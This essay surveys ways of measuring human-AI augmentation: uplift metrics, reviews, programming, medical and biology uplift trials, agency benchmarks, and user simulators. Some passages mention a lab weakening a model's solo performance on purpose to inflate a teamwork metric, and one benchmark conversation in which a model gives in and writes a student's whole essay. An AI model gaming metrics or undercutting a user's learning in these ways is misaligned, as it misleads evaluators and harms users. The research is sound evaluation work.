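Y is the score, K is the model's budget of computing or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Each model has its own f.

Suppose the test has 100 tasks. A bookkeeper who spends ten minutes on each gets 40 right by herself, so f(0, 10) = 40. The AI gets 60 right by itself, so f(K, 0) = 60. When she spends ten minutes on each task with the AI's help, the pair gets 55 right, so f(K, 10) = 55. Her uplift, the result with AI minus the result without it, is 15. The pair's gain over the AI alone is −5.

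A person can lower an AI's score by changing correct answers, so she beats the AI only if she fixes more answers than she spoils. If the bookkeeper spoils 12 of the AI's 60 correct answers and fixes 7 of its 40 wrong ones, she scores 55. She would have scored 60 by accepting every answer.

The value of one more human minute is the slope of f as L increases, ∂f/∂L. To estimate it, the team can repeat the test with eleven minutes for each task. If the pair then gets 56 right, the extra minute is worth one point. The extra minute could help if ten minutes is long enough to start doubting a correct answer but too short to check it. If every further minute also added a point, the pair would match the AI's score at 15 minutes a task.

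| Figure | Formula | In the example | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | f(K, L) | 55 | Anything that improves the pair's work, including an AI that needs the person less |
| Uplift | f(K, L) − f(0, L) | 15 | The same things, because the person's solo score does not depend on the model |
| Gain over the AI alone | f(K, L) − f(K, 0) | −5 | Better use of the person, or a worse AI when it works alone |
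| Value of one more human minute | ∂f/∂L | 1 | Making extra time count for more, or wasting the earlier minutes |

As a measure of augmentation, uplift ranks models in the same order as team score, because the bookkeeper's own 40 points are subtracted whichever model she uses. If a lab built an AI that scored 90 alone and she copied all its answers, her uplift would rise from 15 to 50 even though she contributed nothing.

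The gain over the AI alone would be zero in that case, which would expose the problem. However, a lab could raise this gain by training a model to wait for someone to confirm each step. If the model's solo score fell to 30 and the pair still scored 55, the gain would be 25, even though the model would help bookkeepers no more than before.

The value of one more minute of a person's work is the measure closest to Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power, because an employer will usually pay for extra work only up to what it adds. An AI that makes a bookkeeper's time more productive supports her pay. But the value depends on how much time she has already spent, so a model that wasted her first ten minutes could make the eleventh look valuable.

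Any one of these figures alone would therefore be a poor optimisation target. The Lab recommends publishing separate scores for the person, the AI and the pair, along with the value of extra time and computing. That makes it much harder to hide that people are merely copying the AI, or that a lab has weakened it on purpose. The Lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, but other researchers have been comparing people, AI systems and pairs for years.

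### Pairs usually do worse than the better partner

The result in the bookkeeping example is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It converted 370 results from these experiments to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If bookkeepers' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, an uplift of 15 would be a g of about 0.75, and a loss of 5 would be about −0.25.

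On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). An employer who cared only about the measured result should therefore have used the better one alone.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and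 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

As models overtake people at more tasks, more human-AI pairs will perform worse than the AI alone, even if the models keep getting more helpful. This makes it difficult to keep measuring augmentation over the long term.

The experiments may also understate how well human-AI pairs can perform. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did what it was good at. Most results came from tasks where people chose between set options. On tasks where people created something, such as writing, pairs did slightly better than the better partner working alone (g = 0.19), but the difference could have been due to chance.

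The same three researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was almost the same. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between them was associated with better results on both comparisons, though it may not have caused them. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains for people, whereas the earlier review found no significant effect of explanations.

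In *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, can't show whether the person contributed anything, although running the AI by itself is usually the cheapest part of the experiment. The paper's exact figures are provisional because the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

An AI can also become a worse partner as it becomes more accurate. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or does the task herself, which takes effort. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a model that gets 90 of 100 invoices right, and its ten mistakes could be anywhere. She can't recheck everything, so she accepts all its answers and ends up with 90 right. A second model gets 85 right, but all its mistakes are among the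 20 invoices in foreign currencies. She does those 20 herself and gets 18 right, so together they get 98 right.

Bansal and colleagues calculated the expected result for the team, allowing for the harm from mistakes and the effort of checking, and trained models to maximise that instead of accuracy. On several real datasets, the most accurate model did not produce the best team result. They had to assume how the person would decide, so this is evidence of what could happen with a sensible user, and real users may be less consistent. The study also does not show how often frontier models have become worse at helping people in practice.

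### A test that needs both partners

The 2024 review left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, because it required scores for the person and the AI working separately. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) set out to build programming tasks of that kind. They wrote 45 templates at three levels of difficulty, covering software development, machine learning and data science.

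Each template starts from an ordinary programming problem. To stop an AI from solving it alone, Luo and colleagues added things that make real projects confusing, such as vague requirements, diagrams that contain essential rules, old code with hardly any documentation, and constraints that follow from how a particular business works. They also added tedious code, methods most courses don't teach, and a 60-minute limit so that a person would need the AI's help.

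They then tested each template on AI models and kept it only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions and each of several leading models solved at most one of another 10. A separate AI agent filled in details such as the company, the size of the data and the function names, so that participants would not all get the same task.

The participants were 45 computer science students and recent graduates, all of them East Asian and regular users of coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4, in two sessions held a day apart. Luo and colleagues varied the order and used each problem equally often with and without help. They used a hidden set of tests to determine whether a solution passed.

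| Who did the work | Pass rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 0.67% | 0.23 to 1.94 |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1 to 28.2 |
| Person with Copilot | 31.11% | 22.5 to 41.3 |

With 90 attempts in each human condition, these rates amount to 17 passes without AI and 28 with it. The uplift is about 12 percentage points, and the gain over the AI alone is about 30. The uplift was largest on the hard tasks, where people passed 6.7 percent alone and 23.3 percent with Copilot. About half the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so its help went beyond typing code.

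The gain over the AI alone is much less impressive than it looks, because Luo and colleagues discarded every template that the models could solve, so the AI was bound to score near zero. They did not screen the tasks against people in the same way, and people alone passed nearly a fifth of them. The uplift over people alone is more informative, because the selection did not guarantee that a person would do better with Copilot.

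CentaurEval also goes out of date quickly. It tested models from July 2025 or earlier, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a task stops needing both a person and an AI once an AI can do it alone. They see this as a way to track which tasks still need a person. But it is a serious weakness in a benchmark meant to guide labs for years, because somebody has to keep finding tasks on which models fail and people can help. A newer model could make the person unnecessary without any change in how well it works with people.

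### Programmers, patients and laboratory novices

Besides benchmarks, researchers have used trials often called human uplift studies, which usually assign people at random to work with or without an AI. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies of language models. Seven of the studies tried to measure how much an AI could help someone do harm. AI safety researchers are therefore already familiar with measuring uplift, but they often do so in order to prevent it.

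The best-known trial of programmers, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI made them 19 percent slower. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

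*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a complex task by about 21 percent, although the estimate was very uncertain. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's developers knew their projects so well that AI could give them less new information, and the two trials used different tools and tasks. Uplift depends on the person, the model and the task, so a benchmark that gives a model a single uplift score needs to specify whose uplift was measured.

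METR then tried to repeat its trial with later tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks done with AI took 18 percent less time for developers who had taken part before, and 4 percent less for new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more time for the first group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up.

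The bigger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. According to Dubach, a commentator on AI coding tools, the follow-up had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and between 30 and 50 percent of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial. A developer who expects AI to turn a five-hour job into a one-hour job may withhold it rather than risk having to do it without AI. The trial then measures only the tasks on which AI helps less. METR says the true speedup could be much higher for the developers and tasks that dropped out, and it is changing the trial's design.

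Asking people how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group it looked at. METR suspects that they had its earlier trial in mind, in which developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

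In medical advice, a language model can score well on its own without being much help to the people who use it. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. The participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

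Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, about 60 percentage points below the models alone, and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than people without the models, so the uplift was nil.

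Part of this gap arises because the model alone received a complete written case, while the model in the pair received only what the user chose to type. The same happens at home, where a patient doesn't know which symptoms matter, so a helpful model has to ask. Like SWE-bench, standard medical exam questions give a model no credit for asking. The participants were acting out a written case and the models dated from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for sick people using current models.

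*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested a kind of uplift that most people would not want. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

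So few people finished in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a difference on that measure. Success rates on individual tasks were more informative. The AI group had a higher rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent in the other group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This looks like a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

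One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned against confusing how well people use an AI today with how well they will use it in a few years. Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. Models have improved since then, and people have had more practice with them. Paskov and colleagues also point out that a model can change during a trial and that people in the control group can easily get access to an AI. As it gets harder to keep them from using one, f(0, L), the score of a person without AI, becomes difficult to measure and less relevant. A small research group might do better to compare a new model with a fixed older one, which would still show whether people do better with the new model.

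### Skill, agency and trust

All these trials measure how well people do while they have the AI. To measure retained skill, one has to test them afterward without it. Suppose the bookkeeper scored 40 alone in January, then worked with the AI until June. If she scored 46 alone in June, she may have learned from the AI. If she scored 34, using it may have weakened her skills. A control group of bookkeepers who worked without AI would show how much of the change came from the AI.

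*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey on maths, first during practice and then on an exam without AI. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but did 17 percent worse than them on the exam. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice results by 127 percent and largely removed the harm to exam results. Measuring only how well students did with the chatbot during practice would have favoured both versions over no chatbot, although the ordinary one left students worse at maths.

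Trust is easier to measure in a single session, provided the testers know which of the AI's answers are wrong. In the worked example, the bookkeeper kept 48 of the AI's 60 correct answers (80 percent) and corrected 7 of its 40 mistakes (17.5 percent). Calibrated trust means both figures are high. An AI that sounded equally confident about everything might raise the first figure and lower the second without changing the team score.

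Kulveit and colleagues would add measures of the user's mental effort and sense of control, and of how well the user and the AI recover from misunderstandings. Psychologists and designers already have well-tested questionnaires for some of these. But such methods often need surveys or trained observers, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that the methods don't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of anonymous entries. Two recent benchmarks avoid this problem by testing the AI's behaviour without human participants.

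*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on purpose. It tests AI models for six behaviours that the researchers think support agency: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user, respecting the user's values and keeping some social distance. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. A second model, OpenAI's o3, starts each reply at ten points and deducts points for specific faults.

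In one test, an imaginary student asks for help understanding a statistical result without being told the answer. An older Claude model explained the result outright and scored zero. A newer one suggested a small experiment, asked guiding questions and scored ten. Across 25 models, the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2 percent, though some of the latest models at the time scored between 62 and 81 percent. Later models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent for keeping social distance, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a later and more capable model, scored 12.7 percent.

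To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the crowd's average, while individual crowdworkers scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. So the automatic marks are about as good as a typical rater's, on a subject where people disagree a lot.

This check concerns only the marks. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether higher-scoring models gave people more agency, and they recommend trials of this. They also say developers should not use the scores as optimisation targets. That caution is sensible because the behaviours the benchmark rewards are not always helpful. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a reasonable guess to a clarifying question, but the guess would receive a lower score.

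*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), released in October, is much broader. It turns material from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, into 809 measures. Some check for a helpful behaviour and others for the absence of a harmful one. One language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns, and another decides whether the behaviour occurred. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten recent models.

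The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 percent. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pushed, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

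These figures do not measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told the simulated users to try to make the model fail, and in a separate check, reviewers from the project rated about 71 percent of the conversations they sampled as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model. Still, real students face deadlines too, so giving way under pressure is a weakness in a model.

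Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 measures. Their majority verdict matched the automatic one in 83.3 percent of cases. But on the four measures that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73 percent of the time, and least often on whether the AI had supported the user's learning step by step. The experts judged the example conversations an adequate test in 20 of 33 assessments. The evidence is weakest for learning, which is also where the models did worst and where a benchmark for augmentation would most need to be accurate.

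Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on a measure of support for agency without making any user more independent. Yet they suggest that developers could feed failures on autonomy and learning back into training, which is close to what Sturgeon and colleagues advise against. Sturgeon's team has the better case until somebody shows that higher scores go with better results for users. Researchers could test this by adapting the trial in Turkey. They could give some students a model that scores high for encouraging learning and others a model that scores low, then compare how the two groups do in an exam without AI.

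### Why counting collaborative chats is not enough

Anthropic has a record of what real people do with its models, which neither benchmark has. Its Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the style of interaction. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check something. The 52 percent share of augmentation that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from this index.

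Labeling a conversation "augmentation" or "automation" describes how a person worked with Claude but leaves out what they got from it. A bookkeeper who spends an hour refining a report with Claude may end up with a worse report than she would have written alone, yet the conversation still counts as augmentation. If she has Claude match invoices and uses the time for harder work, the conversation counts as automation, even though she can now do more.

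A better model could even lower the share of exchanges labelled augmentation. Suppose Claude misreads a bank statement, and the bookkeeper needs four messages to work out the right figures. That exchange could easily be labelled augmentation. If the next version reads the statement correctly the first time, she will hand over the task and end the conversation. The share also depends on who uses Claude and for what. If companies moved their most automated work to a product the count excludes, the share would rise without anyone working differently.

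The index also tracks the longest tasks that users complete successfully with Claude. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this implicitly measures the user and Claude together, since users choose suitable tasks, correct mistakes and do some of the steps themselves. The result is closer to a team score, but the index has no score for the person alone or Claude alone to compare it with. Anthropic could get a real comparison by randomly giving some users a different version of Claude and recording what they accomplish. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists such experiments inside a live product as one way to run a centaur evaluation. A university team would need Anthropic's help to run one on Claude's users.

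## Can simulated users make such measures cheap enough to train on?

A university team that cannot experiment on a lab's users has to recruit its own, and it needs a lot of them. Suppose half of all bookkeepers find the double payment with help from an older model, and the team wants to know whether a new model helps more. Each bookkeeper gets one task and one of the two models. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and only a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (its significance level). The number of people needed in each group is then about

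n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. One person's result, pass or fail, has a variance of p(1 − p). Comparing two groups doubles that, and the two standards together multiply it by about 7.8, which makes roughly 16.

At a success rate of 50 percent, the team needs 400 people per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and 1,600 per group to detect 5 points. If each person takes half an hour and is paid $30 an hour, the larger trial would cost $48,000, and the next model would need another trial. Most of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues examined were much smaller, with a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people in two equal groups, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

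Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people needed, but people still have to do every task. A lab can rerun an automatic test such as SWE-bench as often as it likes, paying only for computing. To make tests of teamwork equally cheap, researchers replace the person with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user.

### A customer with a hidden goal

The best-known example is tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Two of its four creators were also among SWE-bench's creators. Before each conversation, the simulator receives instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, it plays a customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The instructions can also include a persona, such as an impatient customer who expects short answers. The simulator writes the first message, the agent replies or looks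 something up in the company's database, and this continues until the simulator ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer everything the task required.

Unlike SWE-bench, tau-bench gives an agent a reason to ask questions, because the user has information the agent needs. But the agent does all the work on the database. A successor, tau²-bench, lets the user act too. Even there, a high score shows that the agent and the user finished the task, but the user may be no more capable afterwards.

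Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), including John Yang of SWE-bench, came closer to simulating teamwork in *Collaborative Gym*. The person and the agent share a workspace, such as a text editor, and either can act or send a message at any time. Together they plan trips, write the related-work sections of research papers or analyse tables of data. In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the person and has knowledge and preferences that the agent can discover only by communicating.

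With GPT-4o as the agent too, collaboration raised the average quality of travel plans from 0.59 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this average covers only plans finished within a step limit, and the share that met the limit fell from 87 to 75 percent. If missing plans count as zero, the agent did slightly better alone, at 0.52 against 0.48. But real users preferred the best collaborative agents to autonomous ones in 86 percent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for related-work sections. Even so, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 percent of the cases with real users.

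### Giving a question credit for a later answer

Researchers can also train a model on simulated conversations, as *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Ordinary training from human feedback mostly rewards each reply by itself. A clarifying question doesn't solve the user's problem immediately, so the model learns to answer straight away instead of asking.

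CollabLLM's training instead scores a reply by simulating what happens next. The model reads the conversation so far and writes several possible replies. For each one, a simulator based on GPT-4o-mini continues the conversation with the model for up to two more turns. Its instructions tell it to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. Because a user could react in different ways, the training method samples three continuations for each reply. It then scores each whole conversation, including the part before the reply:

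R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference, for example by running tests on code. Tokens measure how much the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for length. Interactivity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The reply's reward is the average of R over the three continuations, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

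In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks about such choices first. A judge that scores only the immediate reply rates the code higher. Suppose, using invented scores and token counts, that two of the three conversations that follow the question end with a correct program, and that each uses 1,000 tokens and scores 0.8 for interactivity. With λ, the penalty per token, at 0.0005, the value Wu and colleagues used for coding, the question scores 0.67 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.97. If only one of the three conversations that follow the immediate code succeeds, and each uses 1,400 tokens and scores 0.4 for interactivity, that reply scores 0.33 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.03. The question's score thus includes success that comes two turns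 later.

Wu and colleagues used simulated users to compare their trained model with the original Llama, which was instructed to ask questions. The trained model solved 13 percent of the coding problems, up from 11 percent, and 16.5 percent of the maths problems, up from 12.5 percent. Their headline gain of 18.5 percent averages relative improvements, which makes gains of a few percentage points sound larger. The interactivity rating on writing tasks rose much further, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but training had rewarded interactivity directly.

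On a reading test that was not part of its training, the model asked a clarifying question in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent. But it also asked more often when the question was already clear, answering directly in 72 percent of those cases, down from 90 percent.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, write a document with one of three assistants. Of the CollabLLM users, 57 percent rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 percent of those who used the original Llama. CollabLLM users also took 10 percent less time. But a trial with about 65 people per assistant can reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. Participants also rated their own documents, and the study did not test whether they could write better without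 the assistant afterwards.

### Real customers are harder work

In *CollabLLM*, real users at least agreed with simulated ones about which assistant was better. Two 2026 studies examined the simulators themselves by having people replace the simulated customer in tau-bench.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and used GPT-4o as the agent. They picked 18 retail tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 50 percent. With American participants, the average was 45.2 percent. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent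 of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with people.

Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues used five simulated runs to judge each task's difficulty, and an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. The same agent's score on the full set of retail tasks also varied from 67 to 76 percent depending on which model played the customer.

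The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White Americans who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4 percent with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for the second group, so a lab that relied on them could overlook the people its agent serves worst.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the test easier when they played the customer. They volunteered details such as order numbers, stayed polite and rarely complained. Short messages made up 29 percent of what people wrote but 1 percent of what GPT-4o wrote.

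More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or like people did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models had trouble following complicated instructions. One of them sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Telling a simulator to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like them overall.

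The scoring program also often disagreed with people. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it marked as passes. People were not necessarily right each time, since customers may miss a mistake in a database, but other researchers have also found faults in some tau-bench tasks. Replacing the simulator with people would not by itself make the score a good measure of whether the agent helped.

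### What a faulty simulator teaches

If a simulated bookkeeper gives every detail in her first message, training doesn't reward a model for asking questions. If she accepts any confident explanation, training rewards the model for sounding confident. If she never gets tired, confused or better at her job, training doesn't reward the model for being easy to follow or for teaching her something.

Running more simulations doesn't correct any of this. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error of a success rate is at most half a percentage point, but a simulator that makes the task too easy still inflates the rate. The most lenient simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study inflated it by 14 points.

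In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in training. They trained a small Qwen model several times with the same method, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

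283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements while comparing two assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time.

Role-play training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when measured with the same simulator used in training. In a separate automatic test, using a larger model brought a clear benefit for the WildChat simulator but not for the role-player. This suggests that the role-players lacked information about how people behave, and that a more capable model could not supply it.

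CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing simulator, yet its real users seemed to benefit. Suh and colleagues did not retest it. CollabLLM used a larger model and its training looked ahead from each reply, so role-playing may sometimes be good enough. Suh and colleagues' study is still the better evidence on simulators, because their assistants differed only in the simulator used to train them.

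Suh and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that specially trained simulators were no closer to people. One likely reason for the difference is that WildChat contains open-ended chats much like the writing tasks in Suh and colleagues' study, while a tau-bench customer must follow exact instructions. If so, a simulator of bookkeepers would need records of bookkeepers at work, which a university team would have to collect. Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, so we don't yet know whether even the better simulator can train a model to make people more capable.

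### When a simulation counts as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when simulated participants can support a claim about real ones. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it in place of people in a related study. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, such as choosing which of several trial designs to run, but not for confirming a hypothesis, because a model that matches people in one study may still make systematic errors in the next.

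In one comparison with 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A team that tested new AI models on simulated users could report many benefits that no human user would notice.

For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which combines a human sample with a larger simulated one and adjusts for the differences. Suppose a new model leads an old one by 12 points in thousands of simulated conversations, but the simulator overstated the new model's lead by 7 points on the tasks that real bookkeepers also did. A simple correction would subtract those 7 points and estimate the true lead at 5.

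The team still needs enough bookkeepers to estimate the correction. Even with unlimited simulations and ideal weighting, the number needed is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without simulations, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human results. At a correlation of 0.5, the team would need 300 bookkeepers per group instead of 400. Reducing that to 100 would require a correlation of about 0.87. Hullman and colleagues also warn that the gains may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

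### Three tiers of testing

Kulveit and colleagues propose testing an AI in three tiers: alone, then with surrogates such as simulated users to guide rapid improvements, and finally with real participants when it is close to release. They cite Hullman and colleagues and agree that surrogates cannot replace the final trials. They also say developers need to know that a signal measures what they think it does before they optimise against it.

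Because the best soloist is not always the best adviser, a lab should use the first tier only to set a minimum standard.

Suh and colleagues' results show what could go wrong in the middle tier. They tested their assistants with another simulator, which was based on different human conversations and had not been used in training. The untrained assistant scored 61.1, the one trained with the role-player 73.0 and the one trained with the WildChat simulator 82.8. The new simulator correctly ranked the WildChat-trained assistant first, but it also showed a 12-point gain from role-play training, where people had noticed no improvement. A lab could therefore use a simulator like this to choose which candidate to try on people, but not to decide whether that candidate is better than the model it already has.

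For the final tier, Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real GitHub issues. Separate groups of developers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI asynchronously, and the AI would also attempt the issues alone. With one issue per developer, detecting a 10-point difference between groups would take about 1,200 developers. Having each developer do several issues, as METR did in its trial of programmers, would reduce that number. They would also test the developers without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. None of the simulators described here has been shown to predict whether users learn.

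The trials could also supply the human data that the simulators lack. A small group could fine-tune a simulator on some of its recorded sessions and check it against other people and tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The group would have to keep repeating this, because people may react differently to a new model than to the one in the recordings. A trial with two groups of 400 costs $12,000, so a university team might afford one or two a year, and labs could train on the simulator between trials.

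## Could a measure of human-AI teamwork speed up autonomous agents?

A lab that trains a model to help a simulated bookkeeper might end up with a model that can do the books without her. To help her find a double payment, the model has to read invoices correctly, keep track of what it has checked and detect its own mistakes. An agent that closes the accounts alone needs the same abilities. When work aimed at one ability changes another, the change is called a spillover. If the spillover here is large, a small group that publishes a measure of augmentation in the hope of slowing automation could speed it up.

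### From teamwork to autonomy

Some abilities make a model both a better partner and a better agent. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested four models in a maze where sometimes the AI and sometimes its human partner had the shorter route. Three of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the maze almost every time alone. With a partner, they mostly made the move themselves when their own route was at least as short, and involved the person much more often when the person's route was shorter. Command R, which was much weaker alone, did not show this pattern. Solo skill and good judgement about when to involve a person went together here, but four models in one maze can't establish that either causes the other.

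OpenAI has trained at least one ability that is useful for teamwork with people in order to build better agents. According to Greg Brockman, its training environments for coding included interruptions, which a human partner would also want a model to handle well.

There is also some evidence that skill at teamwork can be separate from skill at working alone. In a pilot study of forecasting, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people's raw cognitive ability predicted how accurate they were alone but not how well they did with AI. Perspective-taking, curiosity and intellectual humility mattered more. But these are qualities of the people, so the study provides little evidence about whether a lab could train one ability in a model without the other.

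A test of human-AI teamwork can also help autonomous agents, because a careful one scores the AI alone as a control, and labs can compete on that score without recruiting participants. CentaurEval, whose programming tasks are meant to need both a person and an AI, already includes an AI-only test. Luo and colleagues released 450 fixed tasks and software that runs a model on them unattended. The software sets up a fresh container, gives the model its instructions, returns test results so that the model can try again, and scores the final attempt. They want other researchers to use it on new models, and they hope their work will help in "developing truly autonomous coding agents".

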